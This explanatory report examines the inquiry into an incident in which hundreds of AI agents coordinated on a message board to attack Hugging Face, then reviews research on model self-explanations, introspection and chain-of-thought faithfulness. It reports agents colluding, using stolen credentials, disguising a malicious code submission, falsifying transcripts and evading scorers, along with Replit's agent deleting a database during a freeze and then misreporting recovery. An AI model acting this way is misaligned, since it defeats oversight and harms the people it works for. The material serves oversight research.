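Wijk and colleagues first tried this on their second visit. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the exercise starting from 2,000 messages and concluded that the set the investigators had been studying held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited them back to work with a fuller set.

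The new set contained every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July whose transcript mentioned the board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages, and this time an analysis agent, an AI agent that reads the records of other AI systems, found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message or a script that posted it. It could not trace the last one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts stop early, and some are missing a stretch because the agent's workspace reset itself.

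These are reasonable readings of a small sample. If the agents in the set had written only 95% of the messages, a sample of 100 would yield 99 or more matches about 4% of the time. The figure of 93 exact matches is less precise, with a margin of about five percentage points either way. That figure is consistent with a separate estimate that 3–4% of activity was lost to resets.

The method would miss an agent that took part without using the board, because the rule selected transcripts that mentioned the board and the sample came from the board itself. Agents also passed messages through other parts of the software store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the store. This fits what the investigators saw, though they didn't check the estimate carefully.

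The fuller set also showed that "PHASEONE", which messages on the board often mentioned, was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators had taken it for the first phase of some joint project, a mistake that anyone who reads only the messages could easily make.

### Checking that the records are genuine

The agents had a motive to tamper with their own transcripts, because they expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Some transcripts, roughly 7% by the investigators' estimate, contained falsified entries. An early search for deception had missed these entries.

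The cases they found were small and obvious. They looked for subtler ones and found none, though they admit that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no trace. They argue that agents were unlikely to go straight from crude tests to perfect concealment, so some cases in between should have turned up. This is a fair argument about agents that were learning as they went and sharing their results, but it would be much weaker for a model that already knew how to conceal its tampering when the run began.

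Where a company stores its logs affects whether AI agents can alter them. Many agents edited the logs they could reach in their workspaces, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so those edits did not affect what the investigators read. An October 2026 post listed in METR's *Updates* argues that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

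An investigator also has to consider whether the company altered the transcripts. OpenAI attested that they were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. An outsider can do little to test such an attestation except look for contradictions, so a record kept by someone else is valuable. Hugging Face reported that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents discovering at about that time that their credentials had stopped working. A forger would have had to get this detail right, though one match doesn't authenticate all 1,300 transcripts.

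### Reading with analysis agents

The investigators couldn't have read all this themselves. A transcript of one million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, is roughly 750,000 words and would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than thirty years of full-time work, and many of the actual transcripts were several million tokens long.

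The investigators delegated most of the reading to analysis agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. Their main method was the sweep, which searched every transcript for one type of behaviour. The model went through each stretch of text, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, returned to some of the transcripts for context and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve sweeps. One produced the figure of 700 attackers. Another searched for agents that thought of alerting a human and produced ten hits, of which between three and six were real, though none of those agents actually alerted one.

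The people read many of the board's messages, selected passages of transcripts and some passages chosen at random. They also questioned nine researchers at OpenAI. Even so, they say they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

This went wrong in several ways. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often buried the most important findings. The investigators struggled to check this analysis, because a snippet of reasoning or a message means little without the text around it. GPT-5.6 Sol also often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made their view of the agents' conduct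 too charitable, or made the collaboration look more impressive than it was.

A more awkward problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped analyse the record, was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Its copies had cooperated with other agents in activity they recognised as out of bounds. A company would normally avoid such a conflict of interest when assigning people to an investigation. The investigators saw no analysis agent lie to them, but they aren't confident they would have caught one that did.

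Despite these problems, the investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help. They also found that better prompts fixed some of them. They still believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but the work would have taken that person thirty years.

Three people could realistically have read a few dozen transcripts closely instead, and for some questions that might have been enough. If nearly every transcript in a random sample contains a remark that the attack was out of bounds, a reader can conclude without AI help that the agents commonly recognised this. But a small sample cannot show who gave orders to whom across hundreds of agents, and it will probably miss an act that only three agents committed. The case for analysis agents is therefore strongest where an investigator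 needs breadth, provided that people then read the passages on which a conclusion depends. Judging how well AI readers perform in general would require evidence from more than one inquiry.

### A malicious submission labelled as diagnostics

A summary can mislead without containing an outright falsehood. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository. The agent described the change as temporary network diagnostics and asked that nobody merge it.

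Wijk and colleagues judge the analysis agent's account of this episode substantially misleading because it did not spell out that the behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. They then had a second analysis agent review the case, and it played down the behaviour further. It suggested that the first account may have overstated the concern, because the agent under investigation had the board's approval and, for all it knew, may have had the repository owner's too.

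The "board" was a group of other agents with no authority over Hugging Face's code, so their approval can't make the submission legitimate. It is evidence of collaboration and belongs under the sixth question. The owner's approval would matter, but "may have had" is no evidence that the owner gave it, and an agent that needs stolen credentials to get into a repository has good reason to think nobody invited it. A reviewer who took the possibility seriously would search the transcript for anything that looked like permission. Neither kind of approval would explain the inaccurate description, because an authorised tester can say what the code does.

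The submission's wording was likely to mislead anyone at Hugging Face who saw it. The investigators think the agent chose the words to look harmless and avoid detection. It is harder to establish whether the agent was trying to fool people or only automated checks, but the reasoning text around the submission would help.

The second analysis agent mentioned the board's approval in its review, so it had the relevant fact but misjudged how much it mattered. More data would not have fixed this error, which was about whose permission counts. A second opinion from the same kind of reader did not help either. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately played down the deception.

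The episode also weakens the evidence for one of the inquiry's main answers. On the fifth question, whether agents tried to conceal their actions, an analysis agent reported that reasoning about evading *human* detection was rare and weak. The investigators count this submission among the strongest examples they know of. If the reader described one of the clearest cases too charitably, it may well have dismissed fainter ones. The answer has some support from OpenAI's researchers, who said their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, though that work was unfinished. The answer may be right, but the size of the search makes it look better established than it is.

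### Testing rival explanations

The investigators concluded that the agents behind the attack mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a news article published before the inquiry reported, had given the more obvious explanation that they wanted to steal the answers to the benchmark.

Their better evidence is what the agents already had. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer for any task, and many were confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. Stealing answers would have gained them little. They needed a way past the scorer, because the ExploitGym paper had led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the answer. In fact OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they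 had. An investigator who knew how OpenAI scored the benchmark but not what the agents had read would find the attack baffling.

The other evidence comes from analysis agents, which labelled the motives expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could receive several labels. They labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs, so the labels alone barely separate the two explanations. When an analysis agent had to choose one main motive for each, it chose the scorer for around 60 and solutions or records for roughly 30. The investigators had no time to inspect this work carefully, and they note that an agent might want records of other runs in order to learn about the scorer. The labels also rest on chains of thought, which aren't always faithful.

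Overall, the evidence favours the scorer as the agents' main motive, but it doesn't rule out an interest in solutions. Many agents seem to have had no clear plan beyond hoping to find something useful to share.

The four readings of the deleted test can also be applied to this case. A misread instruction looks unlikely, because the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, and agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the assignment, although they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. A faulty set-up clearly played a part, since the impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. There was also concealment, and agents often reasoned openly about getting past automated checks.

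The remaining possible explanation is a habit learned in training, which was outside the agreed questions. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. To test this, someone would have to run the model again, with solvable tasks or a plain statement of how the scoring works, and see whether it still looked for accomplices. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The inquiry therefore provides a good deal of evidence about what these agents were after, but very little about how readily the same model would behave this way elsewhere.

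### Reporting confidence

Some of an inquiry's findings are usually more reliable than others, and a final interpreter needs to know which ones can support a decision. The main findings on the Hugging Face attack vary a lot in reliability.

| Finding | Main basis | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | The board's messages, matched to transcripts | A few runs may be missing |
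| About 700 joined the attack | A sweep of all the transcripts | Errors by the AI reader; some agents may have taken part only briefly |
| Agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | What agents already knew, plus labels for 100 of them | Nobody checked the labels carefully |
| Agents rarely tried to evade detection by people | Sweeps for deception | The AI reader was too charitable and may have missed rare cases |

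The first two rows are more than enough to justify cutting off the agents' access, and it hardly matters whether there were 600 attackers or 800. A decision to trust the same model with unsupervised work would depend on the last row, which is the least reliable.

Wijk and colleagues mostly show clearly where they are unsure. They mark paraphrased reasoning with one kind of bracket and the parts they don't understand with another. When their classifier couldn't distinguish attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, they merged the two categories and explained why. A large group of agents, including the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. The investigators suspect some outside process ended the runs, but say they don't know.

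### Access, redaction and independence

METR had published a proposal for investigations like this one on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder describes it, companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The investigators got much less than METR had proposed.

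| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model; GPT-5.6 Sol available for analysis |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
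| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Causes in training out of scope |
| For greater depth, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Causes in training out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site between 30 July and 16 August |

METR had also allowed for narrower first inquiries that would give the public basic facts sooner, and it is fairer to judge this one by that standard. Access also improved during the investigation. OpenAI had planned for a single two-day visit. In early August the investigators asked OpenAI either to supply much broader data or to let them publish with clear warnings about the gaps. OpenAI chose the warnings because the data would take too long to assemble, but reversed that decision after its own check confirmed how much was missing. If the investigators had not measured the gap,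 they would probably have published an account based on less than a third of the activity.

The terms let the investigators describe the scope and conditions of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to 30 verbatim snippets of reasoning, down from over 100 in their private version, and they had to paraphrase others. It removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. In return, they could attach a statement about the redactions. In it, they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the text.

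These terms raise doubts about the inquiry's independence. The company under investigation chose the dates, agreed the questions, selected the data, supplied the analysis model and could edit the result. It also decides whom to invite next time. METR took no payment but accepted free use of the model, which the investigators valued at around $400,000. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

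There are signs that the analysis itself was independent. The published account is hardly flattering to OpenAI, and it lists its own gaps at length. The redaction statement is also useful, because the investigators could have reworded or omitted it if OpenAI had cut something vital. But the statement covers only what they wrote and OpenAI then removed. Questions that OpenAI never agreed to leave no visible gap in the text, and they included the ones on which it had most to lose, such as whether its safeguards were adequate and whether its training had caused the behaviour. The inquiry therefore seems best treated as an independent reading of evidence that OpenAI selected. That is much better than the company's word alone, but well short of an investigation whose members can demand records and publish without permission.

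Later work has looked at some of the excluded areas. METR lists a test, published on 22 October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks probing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In September, METR also announced an inquiry into incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models. Its list, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no report from that inquiry. The list does include reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but those assess the company's account of its own risks and don't reconstruct an incident from the record.

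## Asking a model why it failed

OpenAI had deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so the investigators couldn't question it. A developer who finds a deleted test can usually question the agent, and a natural first step is to ask, "Why did you do that?" The reply arrives in seconds and often sounds candid. It is a self-account, a term that covers anything a model says about why it behaved as it did.

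When asked why it failed, a model generates its reply as it does any other output, one word or word fragment at a time, from the text in view, which includes the conversation so far and the wording of the question. It doesn't look up a stored record of how it reached the earlier decision, and it usually has no access to the logs that the surrounding software keeps. Models are also trained on a great deal of human writing in which people explain and apologise for their mistakes, so they are good at producing what a person in that position might write.

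The blog AI Weirdness demonstrated this by asking ChatGPT to account for things it had never done. In a new conversation, ChatGPT apologised for having recommended a giraffe as chief executive and blamed its reliance on "superficial traits". Another example is more worrying because the explanation was specific and plausible. In response to a complaint that it had advised planting radishes too late, ChatGPT said it had given generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. Someone who really had received bad advice might get much the same reply, and couldn't tell from the reply alone whether it was true.

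### What remains of the earlier computation

As a model processes text, it computes activations, the internal numbers that represent the text at each step. When it writes later words in the same conversation, it can use the activations from earlier ones. So a model asked about its previous answer has the words it wrote and may also have traces of the processing that produced them. But these traces are not a memory of its reasons, and the model might not use them.

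A new conversation starts without those traces.

| Information | Same conversation | New conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages, actions and tool results | Available, unless the software has trimmed them | Only if someone supplies them |
| Activations from the earlier work | Traces available | Gone, though the same model may rebuild something similar from the full transcript |
| Server logs, company decisions, other users' sessions | Only if someone supplies them or connects a tool | Only if someone supplies them or connects a tool |

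A fresh copy of the model therefore has no record of yesterday's failure if a user closes the window and asks about it. Many questions that seem to be about the model's reasons also belong in the last row, where even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't help.

### Replit and Grok

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which should have prevented any change to live systems.

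Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the question Lemkin then asked: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, and the agent confirmed all three. When Lemkin pressed it for reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and it rated the disaster 95 out of 100. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin had asked the agent for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing a model to admit mistakes is a bad idea.

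Only some of this self-account can be checked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The agent's claim that nobody could restore the data was false. In posts that the news site LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and said it had destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback worked when he tried it. (Fortune says instead that he recovered the data manually.) The remark about panicking can't be checked, because no log entry would confirm or refute it. The agent could have drawn it from human writing, which is full of people who panic and do something rash.

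The agent's confession attracted the headlines, but its false claim about the rollback could have done more damage, since a more trusting user would have given up on the data. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up the claim or lacked information about the recovery options. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged its answers. Replit didn't need to know whether anything like panic had occurred in order to make changes. It separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

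Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave conflicting answers about its brief suspension from the social network X in August 2025. According to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), Grok told users that the suspension followed its statement that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza. It also attributed the suspension to technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had reported. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers. The Indian news site BOOM reports that Grok called a screenshot of the suspension "a fake" but acknowledged the suspension in other posts.

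Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason. He had an interest in playing the matter down, and RTHK found no official explanation, so any of Grok's answers might have been right. But X suspended the account, and Grok could have known why only if someone had told it or it had found a report. People noticed the contradictions because Grok replies to many people in public. An overseer who asks an agent once, in private, hears only one explanation and can't tell from it whether the agent would give someone else a different one.

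### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Anthropic's researchers have compared a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with some of the computation that produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku on short, simple tasks, including adding 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude using parallel paths for this sum. One path approximated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95.

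When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do the arithmetic directly, and so developed its own method.

The explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong with it. Claude also had no apparent reason to hide how it adds. A model's false account of how it did something is therefore weak evidence of concealment. An overseer who catches an agent giving a wrong reason for deleting a test shouldn't conclude from that alone that it meant to deceive.

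This is one finding about a small model doing a simple sum. Anthropic says the method behind it captures only a fraction of the computation, and that the tools may introduce artefacts. Understanding a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, so an overseer can't do this with a coding agent's transcript of a million words.

### Sarkar's exoplanations

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these statements are not explanations. When a user asks a model to explain its output, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the activations, parameters or training data that produced the first output. Sarkar argues that the model has no access to these when it writes its answer, so the answer can't reflect them. He calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process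 it appears to describe.

One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that they were real and could be found in legal databases. Sarkar proposes that when users ask a chatbot to explain itself, it should respond with a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against its earlier answer. He thinks such arguments can help people reflect on an output, provided nobody mistakes them for a description of how the model produced it.

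This argument seems right about new conversations and about training data, which a model can't consult to find out where a habit came from. It is weaker within a single conversation, because the model can draw on earlier activations when it produces later words. We need experiments to find out whether models use those activations to report on themselves.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

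Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed the best-known test, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). He records a model's activations when the prompt asks about a word such as "dust", then subtracts the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents the concept. He then tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it and asks whether it detects one. In injection trials, he adds the pattern to the activations while the model answers, and in control trials he adds nothing. The model succeeds only if it reports an injected thought, names the right concept, notices the thought before mentioning the word, and stays coherent.

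Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the patterns at the strength and point in the network that worked best. The publicly released models he tested never claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Injecting the patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 start answering yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

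Some of the failures resemble what an overseer might see. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model in one reply denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm, so the concept was visibly affecting its output. He also asked the model simply whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, which is closer to an ordinary user's question than the main experiment is. Only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

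In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as if it were the model's own reply, and the model disowned it as an accident. When he also planted the pattern for "bread" in the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its answer depended partly on earlier activations, which Sarkar argues it can't reach. But accepting the word was a mistake, because the model had never chosen it.

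Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect a concept injected during an earlier exchange. They injected the concept into a Qwen model while it processed a fixed first exchange, removed the injection, and only then asked about it. When they asked the question alone, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability was 39.9%, compared with 0.8%. The same document lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Traces of the injection seem to last into the later exchange, but whether they affect the answer depends heavily on what else is in the prompt.

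### Noticing that something is odd

Replications on models that anyone can download show more clearly what this ability is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. At the best injection points, the Qwen model reported an injection 53.9% of the time and Llama 31.7%, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials on each. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong one, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

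Their controls also give reason for caution. At many injection points, the models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that they had, which suggests a bias towards "yes" on such questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this bias to be a serious problem in small models. It asked them questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and concluded that injections made them more likely to say yes without making them better at detecting the injection. It adds that larger models may not have this problem.

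Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that detecting an injection doesn't show that a model is introspecting. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same occasions, so a correct answer can't show which of the two the model is reporting. They added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often classed these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two.

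Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. A model's self-report can therefore be accurate even if the model has no access to its own internal states. Similarly, an agent may correctly explain a deletion by pointing to an error message in the transcript without such access, since a careful reader could have made the same inference.

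The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which found internal features in Google's Gemma 3 27B that respond to an injection and suppress the features that otherwise produce a default "no". The model could not detect injections before the stage of training in which developers teach a model to prefer some responses to others. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. So there appears to be a real internal signal, which training can teach a model not to report. An overseer therefore has as much reason to check a model's denial as its confession.

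The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both sides accept that models can sometimes detect that something is unusual, but they differ over whether this counts as self-monitoring. An overseer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a model's report that something was unusual doesn't explain why it deleted a test.

Some evidence suggests that models can describe their general tendencies. Lederman and Mahowald cite work in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-taking. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were trained to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a decision, and then reported those weights accurately. These reports may reflect stored knowledge about the model rather than observation of a decision as it happened. Asking an agent whether it tends to delete failing tests may therefore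 get a better answer than asking why it deleted a particular one, though that would need a separate experiment.

Lindsey ran his experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the replications used open models. Current commercial systems may well do better, and Lindsey expects that the capacity may develop further. But even if the 20% figure rose a lot, it would still measure only how often models notice planted words, not how well they explain their failures.

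### Where the comparison with people stops

People aren't especially reliable at explaining their own behaviour either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe its causes and offer plausible reasons instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all rejected the idea when the researchers suggested it. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to their own results, in which a real signal that something is off comes with an invented account of what it is.

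The comparison is a reminder not to hold a model to a standard that people fail, but it doesn't justify trusting the two equally. When people guess at their own motives, they at least use a theory about people. Claude's story about carrying the 1 is also a theory about people, and it describes quite accurately how a schoolchild adds, but not how Claude does. The shoppers could also remember something of the event the next day, whereas a model in a new conversation can't.

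People seem better than models at judging their own performance afterwards. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a study in which people and models estimated their scores before and after several tasks. Both were overconfident, but people lowered their estimates after doing the task. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4 right. The data span two years up to 2025, so some of the models are old, and estimating a score is much simpler than explaining a failure.

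Overseers have an advantage over researchers who study people. An engineer can rerun a coding agent from almost exactly the same point, with one detail changed and no memory of the first run, as often as the budget allows. Nobody can make the shoppers choose again with the stockings in a different order and no memory of their first choice.

### Checking the agent's account

A model's explanation of its own failure can still save time, because a model with the whole transcript in context may identify the step that led to the failure faster than a person would. The overseer should treat this explanation as a hypothesis, work out what else would be true if it were correct, check the log for it, and then rerun the task without the alleged cause.

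In the deleted-test case, the developer should first save the transcript and files, then question the agent in a copy of the original conversation where it can't change anything. A neutral wording, such as "What happened to the test file, and what led to it?", gives the agent less to agree with than Lemkin's question did. It also helps to ask, in another copy, about something that never happened, such as why the agent edited a configuration file it hadn't touched. If the agent explains that edit too, its account of the deletion deserves little weight.

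Suppose the agent says it removed the test because the function being tested no longer existed. If that is true, the project's history should show that someone had removed the function, and the transcript should show the agent discovering this before it deleted the test. If the function is still there, the explanation is false. If the function is gone but the agent never looked for it, its absence may justify the deletion but probably isn't why the agent deleted the test.

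| The agent's account | What the log should contain | What to change in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| It took the instruction to mean "get rid of the failure" | An early plan in those terms, and a report that mentions the deletion | The ambiguous phrase |
| The test contradicted the specification | A comparison of the two before the deletion | The faulty expected answer |
| The function no longer existed | A search for it that found nothing | Restore the function, in a form that still fails the test |
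| It panicked | Nothing in particular | Nothing anyone can remove |

An account like the last one predicts nothing, so it should carry no weight in the decision, however contrite it sounds.

An overseer can tell from the log that an agent had a piece of information, but needs the rerun to test whether the information made a difference. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test on a model that was naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using that representation to reach its answer. An overseer without access to the internals can change the task instead.

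Agents vary from run to run, so a single rerun is rarely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent deletes the test in 6 of 20 runs (30%) with nothing changed. After the engineer restores the function, one run without a deletion is weak evidence, because 70% of runs would have no deletion anyway. If the true rate were still 30%, ten such runs in a row would happen only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). If the agent still deletes the test in about a third of runs, the missing function was probably not the reason, and a shortcut learned in training becomes more likely.

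The change has to be small. The restored function must still fail the test, since otherwise the agent has no failing test to delete and the deletions will stop regardless of their cause. An engineer who also tells the agent to leave tests alone has changed two things. Even if only the wording is made clearer, a rerun can't fully separate a misunderstanding from a learned habit.

Reruns also do little to show whether the agent was hiding something. An agent that had deliberately concealed the deletion might give the same innocent explanation as one that had not, and that explanation might name a real contributing cause. Evidence of concealment still has to come from the steps the agent took. Some developers now train models to admit misconduct, and a chain of thought written before the act may be more informative than an answer given afterwards, but both need evidence that they are reliable.

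If nobody can rerun the task because the developer has withdrawn the model or the original set-up no longer exists, the incident report should quote the agent's account as an unverified statement and keep it separate from the findings. The overseer can often test a claim about the outside world directly, without working out why the agent made it, as Lemkin did when he tried to restore the database.

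## Reading a model's reasoning text and trained admissions

An agent writes its chain of thought before it acts, so this text can't be a story made up afterwards for a developer who has found the deleted test. It may have helped cause the deletion, since every word a model produces depends partly on the words before it. Developers have also trained models to report their own misconduct straight after finishing a task. Both kinds of text deserve more attention than an ordinary reply to "Why did you do that?", but an admission in either is much better evidence than the lack of one.

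### Why reasoning text can be informative

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argue for reading a model's reasoning text in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They say the text may reveal misconduct because a model has to write out its intermediate steps on some tasks and tends to do so even when it doesn't have to.

The first reason comes from the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading models use. A Transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers, and information can travel up the stack but not back down. Once a result reaches the top, the model can work on it further only by writing it out and reading it back in at the bottom. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the text. People can usually follow that text because models first learn from human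 writing, but there is no guarantee that people will always be able to.

The second reason is that models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning, which is useful but not guaranteed. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. Developers often reward a reasoning model for its final result and don't grade the reasoning, so there has been less pressure on the reasoning to look good than on the final answer.

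An agent can delete a test with one short command, without much reasoning. It could do so for a bad reason and never write that reason down, so an overseer who finds nothing suspicious in the text has learned little. An agent that spent hours disguising the deletion across several files would more likely have needed to plan in writing. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous acts need little reasoning, and that even on a hard task the model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

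### Counting admitted cues

To measure how often reasoning text leaves out a cause of a model's answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text includes the cue as a reason for the answer.

The approach goes back to Turpin and co-authors in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which the prompt always put the correct option in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and in their explanations the models gave reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

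Those models reasoned only because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and co-authors tested two models that developers had trained to reason at length, using six kinds of cue, including an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning isn't a sign of candour. When further training taught models to exploit such cues for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This last result is worrying for the deleted test, because a shortcut learned in training is one of the explanations an overseer has to consider.

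Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and similar cues. The models switched to the cued answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the cue in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. That rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the cue. Bigger models did not acknowledge cues reliably more often than smaller ones.

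| Cue pointing to the wrong answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor supposedly believes it | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains it as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models were more open about cues that suggested rule-breaking than about social pressure. The wording may explain part of this difference, since the last cue also told the model to use the information. But if the pattern holds for agents, an overseer should worry most about ordinary, respectable influences. For example, an agent might read a project comment saying that the lead engineer considers the test pointless, then delete the test and write a purely technical justification. Only a rerun without the comment would show whether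 it had influenced the agent.

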